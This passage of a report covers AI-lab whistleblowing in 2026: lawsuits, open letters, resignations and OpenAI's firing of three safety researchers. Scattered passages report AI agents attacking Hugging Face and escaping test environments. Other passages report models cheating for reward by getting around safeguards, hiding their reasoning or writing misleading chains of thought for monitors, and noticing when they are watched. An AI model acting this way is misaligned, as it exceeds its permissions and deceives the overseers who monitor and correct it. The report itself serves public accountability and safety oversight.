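In June a former xAI engineer sued the company in a California state court. He claims xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Other former staff had told The Washington Post that safety teams at X and xAI repeatedly warned management about abusive images, and that xAI's safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025. Their account makes it more believable that he raised concerns, but it doesn't show why xAI fired him.

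Bias in a chatbot falls far short of SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. The engineer would probably have a stronger claim under an older California law, section 1102.5, if he reasonably suspected that the bias broke a rule against discrimination. His case could also produce better evidence than the year's other disputes, because a court can order both sides to hand over documents and testify under oath.

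### The July letter on pacing

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that they included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The signatories asked for tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, and for an international effort to slow it while safety research caught up. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, says she coined the term "pacing" for this deliberate slowing.

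Only thirteen people had signed the Right to Warn letter two years earlier, several of them anonymously. A letter with 1,300 signatures is safer to sign, since a lab can hardly dismiss everyone on the list. But that many people at competing companies can agree only on something general, and none of them could include what they had seen in a test log.

An internal channel could not have handled this request. If Ruth asked her lab to slow down, her manager could answer that competitors would carry on without it, the reason Anthropic gave when it dropped its pledge to pause. The signatories avoided that objection by asking for a slowdown that applied to everyone.

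Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the letter. But OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In early September he announced on X that he was resigning. Nolan dates the post to 7 September, and PBS News (2026) dates it to 8 September.

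Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had grasped this but believed they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would be as careful. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he urged other researchers to use "this moment to call for different conditions". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026).

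Coxon resigned from Anthropic partly because of a report on the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI, a rival, had let METR and Redwood Research publish days earlier. He said the report had shocked him, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were. He said researchers had methods that could nudge an AI towards better behaviour but no reliable way to align it.

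Hubinger's estimate attracted the most attention. Financial Express later attributed it to Anthropic, though it was his personal estimate, and reported critics who call such claims unscientific because nobody can verify them. The estimate is close to the 10% that a typical machine-learning researcher gave for a similar outcome in a 2022 survey, so Hubinger could have reached it without inside knowledge. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. This statement is more informative than his estimate because he leads the relevant research and would know if there were a plan.

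Coxon resigned days before Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators, so his resignation probably affected the timing. But the idea of pacing came from the July letter, and the Hugging Face attack had already made outside scrutiny more urgent, so it is impossible to say how much credit he deserves.

The federal government was less receptive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) reported that President Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "hoax". The kind of international effort the letter had proposed could not happen without American support.

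### David Robinson's complaint about culture

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for more than three years. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In October, after resigning, he published an article in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Financial Express reports that Robinson agreed with others who had left that the labs weren't being careful enough, but thought new rules would not be sufficient. OpenAI releases a system, watches for problems and then strengthens the safeguards. He considered this too risky for models that can act alone, and wanted labs to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where several layers of protection stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He also called for new scientific work on controlling autonomous systems, since experience from other industries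 would not be enough.

OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both that year. Its September pause followed an incident, which is the trial and error Robinson objected to, but it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. These examples can't easily settle his complaint, because it concerns how people work every day. It would also be hard to report under OpenAI's policy, which covers broken rules and cases where the right people don't have enough information about a danger, because a hurried team could follow the rules and keep those people informed.

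### The dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak worked on safety, and the other two on alignment. The Journal's investigation, published three weeks later and republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of how the firings happened.

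All three had argued for keeping a model's chain of thought readable. This is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and staff can search it for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on the subject before they joined OpenAI, and Wang was a co-author. OpenAI's researchers used chains of thought to find out why its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

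In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies discussed designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

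Greenblatt was also working for METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, had argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

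On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the article confused. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings at 2 pm.

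Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the researchers deny sharing any outside OpenAI. They say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason, none in writing.

| Researcher | Reason given, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company intellectual property |
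| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI says the three broke its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved app, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access in itself. The company has not described the information it believes they mishandled.

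### The researchers' letter

According to Le Goff's *OpenAI : nouvelle enquête sur trois licenciements contestés*, the three dismissed researchers published a letter on 8 October. KJZZ says it was addressed to OpenAI's safety leadership, while the Journal says it was addressed to the board. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to make sure people could still monitor its models, and to let its safety staff talk openly with researchers elsewhere. They worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with groups like METR.

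OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. In an internal memo the day before the letter appeared, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. Wang replied that she would wait to see what OpenAI did.

The researchers also wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This claim is second-hand and helps their case, but an unexplained dismissal is likely to frighten more people than an explained one. If OpenAI had said that Korbak sent a particular file to a particular person, other employees would know what to avoid. Because it didn't, a cautious employee might stop talking to evaluators altogether, even about subjects OpenAI wants them to discuss.

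### Whether the reasons were a pretext

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought the reasons were probably pretexts because they were weak and different for each person, yet OpenAI fired all three at the same time. The Journal's reporting offers a partial explanation, since one leak investigation could have turned up a different violation by each researcher, and a company might reasonably act on all of them together. But if OpenAI was looking for the source of an article and never found it, the violations it cited may not be why it wanted them to leave.

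The disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that an employee leaked something. If 90% of leakers and 70% of innocent employees use disappearing messages, finding them on a phone should raise the estimate only to 12.5%. Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI may be unable to prove what the researchers told Greenblatt, and the researchers may be unable to prove what they left out.

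OpenAI also had good reason to worry about security. Free Press Journal reports that police had arrested a Saudi national weeks earlier for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company. The arrest makes an aggressive search for leaks easier to understand, but it doesn't make these three any more likely to be responsible.

### What OpenAI's policy forbids

OpenAI's reporting policy treats the unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct, and an evaluator is a third party. Whether an employee broke this rule depends on whether the information was confidential and whether anyone had authorised the disclosure, not on how often he spoke to METR or which app he used. Balesni didn't break it if he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed the secrets first, but he did if he revealed more in a Signal chat than his permission covered.

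Wang's case fits the rule even less well. Opening an executive's email might violate an access policy, but it would be disclosure only if she passed something on, which she denies.

The same policy forbids retaliation. OpenAI prefers staff to raise AI safety concerns in ordinary research discussions, as Balesni did when he circulated his proposal and Korbak did when he asked for METR to get more access. Dismissing them for this would be misconduct. However, raising a concern does not give an employee permission to reveal secrets. Whether OpenAI acted properly therefore depends on what the messages contained and why its executives acted, and OpenAI's own staff judged both.

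Someone in Ruth's position would be safer with written permission naming the outsider, the subjects they may discuss and the app they may use. OpenAI could have written such a rule long before October. It had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. After that dispute, the company knew staff might disagree with it about what they could show outsiders.

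### Architecture and behaviour

The article in The Information was about a model's architecture, whereas METR and Redwood spent their six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had behaved, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. An investigator can read what agents did to Hugging Face without knowing how OpenAI designed the model. Korbak's frequent contact with METR is therefore poor evidence that he leaked the design, especially since he could hardly have done his job without it.

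The two subjects did overlap, however. Greenblatt was involved in both, and Balesni's proposal was about architecture. Someone who reads thousands of chains of thought might also notice that a model is writing down less and guess why. An architectural idea, unlike a checkpoint, is short enough to send in a text message. OpenAI therefore had grounds to ask what the researchers and Greenblatt had discussed, but those grounds were much weaker than proof of a leak.

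Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes architecture, so an Anthropic employee can tell in advance which conversations are allowed. The rule is harder to apply in practice, because an architecture that hides a model's reasoning is itself an alignment risk. Balesni's main concern would have been one of the hardest to discuss under this rule.

### What followed the dismissals

OpenAI kept working with METR. On 22 October it announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems on site. IT之家's *三名被解雇的 OpenAI 安全研究员否认泄密*, a Chinese news article, reports that the researchers found many security flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure and that OpenAI blacked out almost half of their final report. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws. Publishing a full list might have helped attackers, but readers can't judge whether that risk justified removing so much.

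Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on 31 October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep OpenAI's model pause in place until there was independent oversight. IT之家 had reported six days earlier that OpenAI resumed training at the beginning of October, so it's unclear how much of the pause remained.

Korbak wanted companies to write clear rules for how employees may deal with auditors. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research includes a rule on conversations with employees that OpenAI has not approved in advance. The rule is clearer than what Korbak had, though he had been arguing for more openness.

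### The anonymous warnings of November

On 24 November Axios published the report by Mills, in which more than two dozen sources described the debate over unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

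Her sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, and this cheating can include getting around safeguards. The most advanced internal models had also hidden their reasoning or written misleading chains of thought to satisfy the people monitoring them. Balesni had been trying to prevent something close to this. If the sources are right, his concern was well founded, regardless of what, if anything, he told Greenblatt.

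Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had said publicly in September that models were getting better at recognising when people were watching them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. This gives the anonymous account some support from a named source.

Outsiders can also partly check the claim that the labs' best models are unreleased. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts came from an unreleased model, and Mills adds that a mathematician at Anthropic used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Anthropic called the model's improvement "noticeable" but smaller than its previous big advance, and said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never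 intends to sell. A lab may therefore keep a model private for ordinary reasons, so the existence of an unreleased model is not evidence that staff think it's too dangerous.

The claims about hidden reasoning are much harder to check, because the evidence is in logs that the companies hold. Interviews with two dozen sources also don't show what share of employees agree with them, because some of the people Mills spoke to were outside the companies and contented employees have less reason to call a reporter.

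Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. A few days earlier, it had described a system called Control Room, which lets it monitor the computing jobs its models run and stop them quickly, according to Inc. Russia. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Because these steps are costly, they count against the view that executives care only about revenue, but they don't resolve the employees' doubts about whether such steps are sufficient.

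The report includes a proposal that labs stop releasing their most capable models and use them only internally, with outsiders benefiting through finished products. Customers couldn't misuse such a model directly, but Ruth's colleagues would still be using it on company servers. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point to Axios. Pachocki has instead proposed that the labs agree in advance on a level of capability beyond which they would need further safety guarantees. Altman praised the idea, but the labs have no binding agreement to follow it.

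Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

### Comparison with earlier cases

AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases in AI and technology and had published 22 of them by March 2026. The whistleblower is named in six, including the cases of Daniel Kokotajlo, Timnit Gebru and Facebook's Frances Haugen, and anonymous in the other 16. The collection predates most of the events of 2026, so it is a useful comparison for them.

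AIWI classifies four of the six named people as having raised their concern internally first. Balesni and Korbak did too, and the xAI engineer says he did. Coxon and Robinson may have, but people know only about their public statements.

AIWI also reports that all six cases had some impact on the company, but it counts public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact, and a case that attracted none would have been hard to find. Some cases did produce concrete changes. Google dropped a censored search engine for China after Jack Poulson resigned and campaigned against it, and Lukasz Krupski's reports to American regulators contributed to Tesla's recall of two million vehicles. Among the 2026 cases, Coxon's has the strongest claim to have produced such a change, but that claim is disputed.

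The personal consequences varied widely. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* reports that Kokotajlo risked equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. He and two of the others went on to set up organisations. Shane Jones, who complained about violent images from a Microsoft product, still works at the company. Krupski won two legal cases and received about £10,000 but is still unemployed, so even a successful claim may not restore a career.

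Anonymous disclosure has become much more common. AIWI found 16 anonymous cases in a single year, compared with six named ones over nearly a decade, and the Axios report continues the trend. However, AIWI's summary attributes six of the anonymous cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, while its list contains seven and six respectively. Some entries concern matters other than dangerous research, such as delays in building data centres. AIWI also did not ask the companies for their side.

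In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They suggest that a whistleblower programme will work better if it pays rewards, protects people and lets them report anonymously. Their sample is broader than AIWI's, but both consist of people who spoke up, so neither can show why colleagues who knew the same facts kept quiet.

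### Concerns that stay inside

A concern that a lab handles well usually leaves no public trace. Suppose employees at one lab raise 200 concerns in a year, managers resolve 190, and the other ten reach the press. At a second lab, employees raise 20, managers resolve ten, and the other ten reach the press. Each lab would get ten news stories, although the first failed to resolve 5% of its concerns and the second 50%. A third lab, where employees were too frightened to complain, would get no stories and so would look better than both.

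Failed internal complaints can also stay hidden for a long time. On 29 September The New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had warned executives about weak security and monitoring before some of the company's agents escaped their test environments, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*. If the agents had never escaped, the public might not have heard about those warnings, and outsiders could not have judged whether the executives were right to discount them.

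Successful dissent is even harder to see. Someone at OpenAI may have persuaded the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. That employee would have had more effect on a dangerous model than most of the people who resigned in 2026, but OpenAI has not said whether its staff disagreed about the decision.
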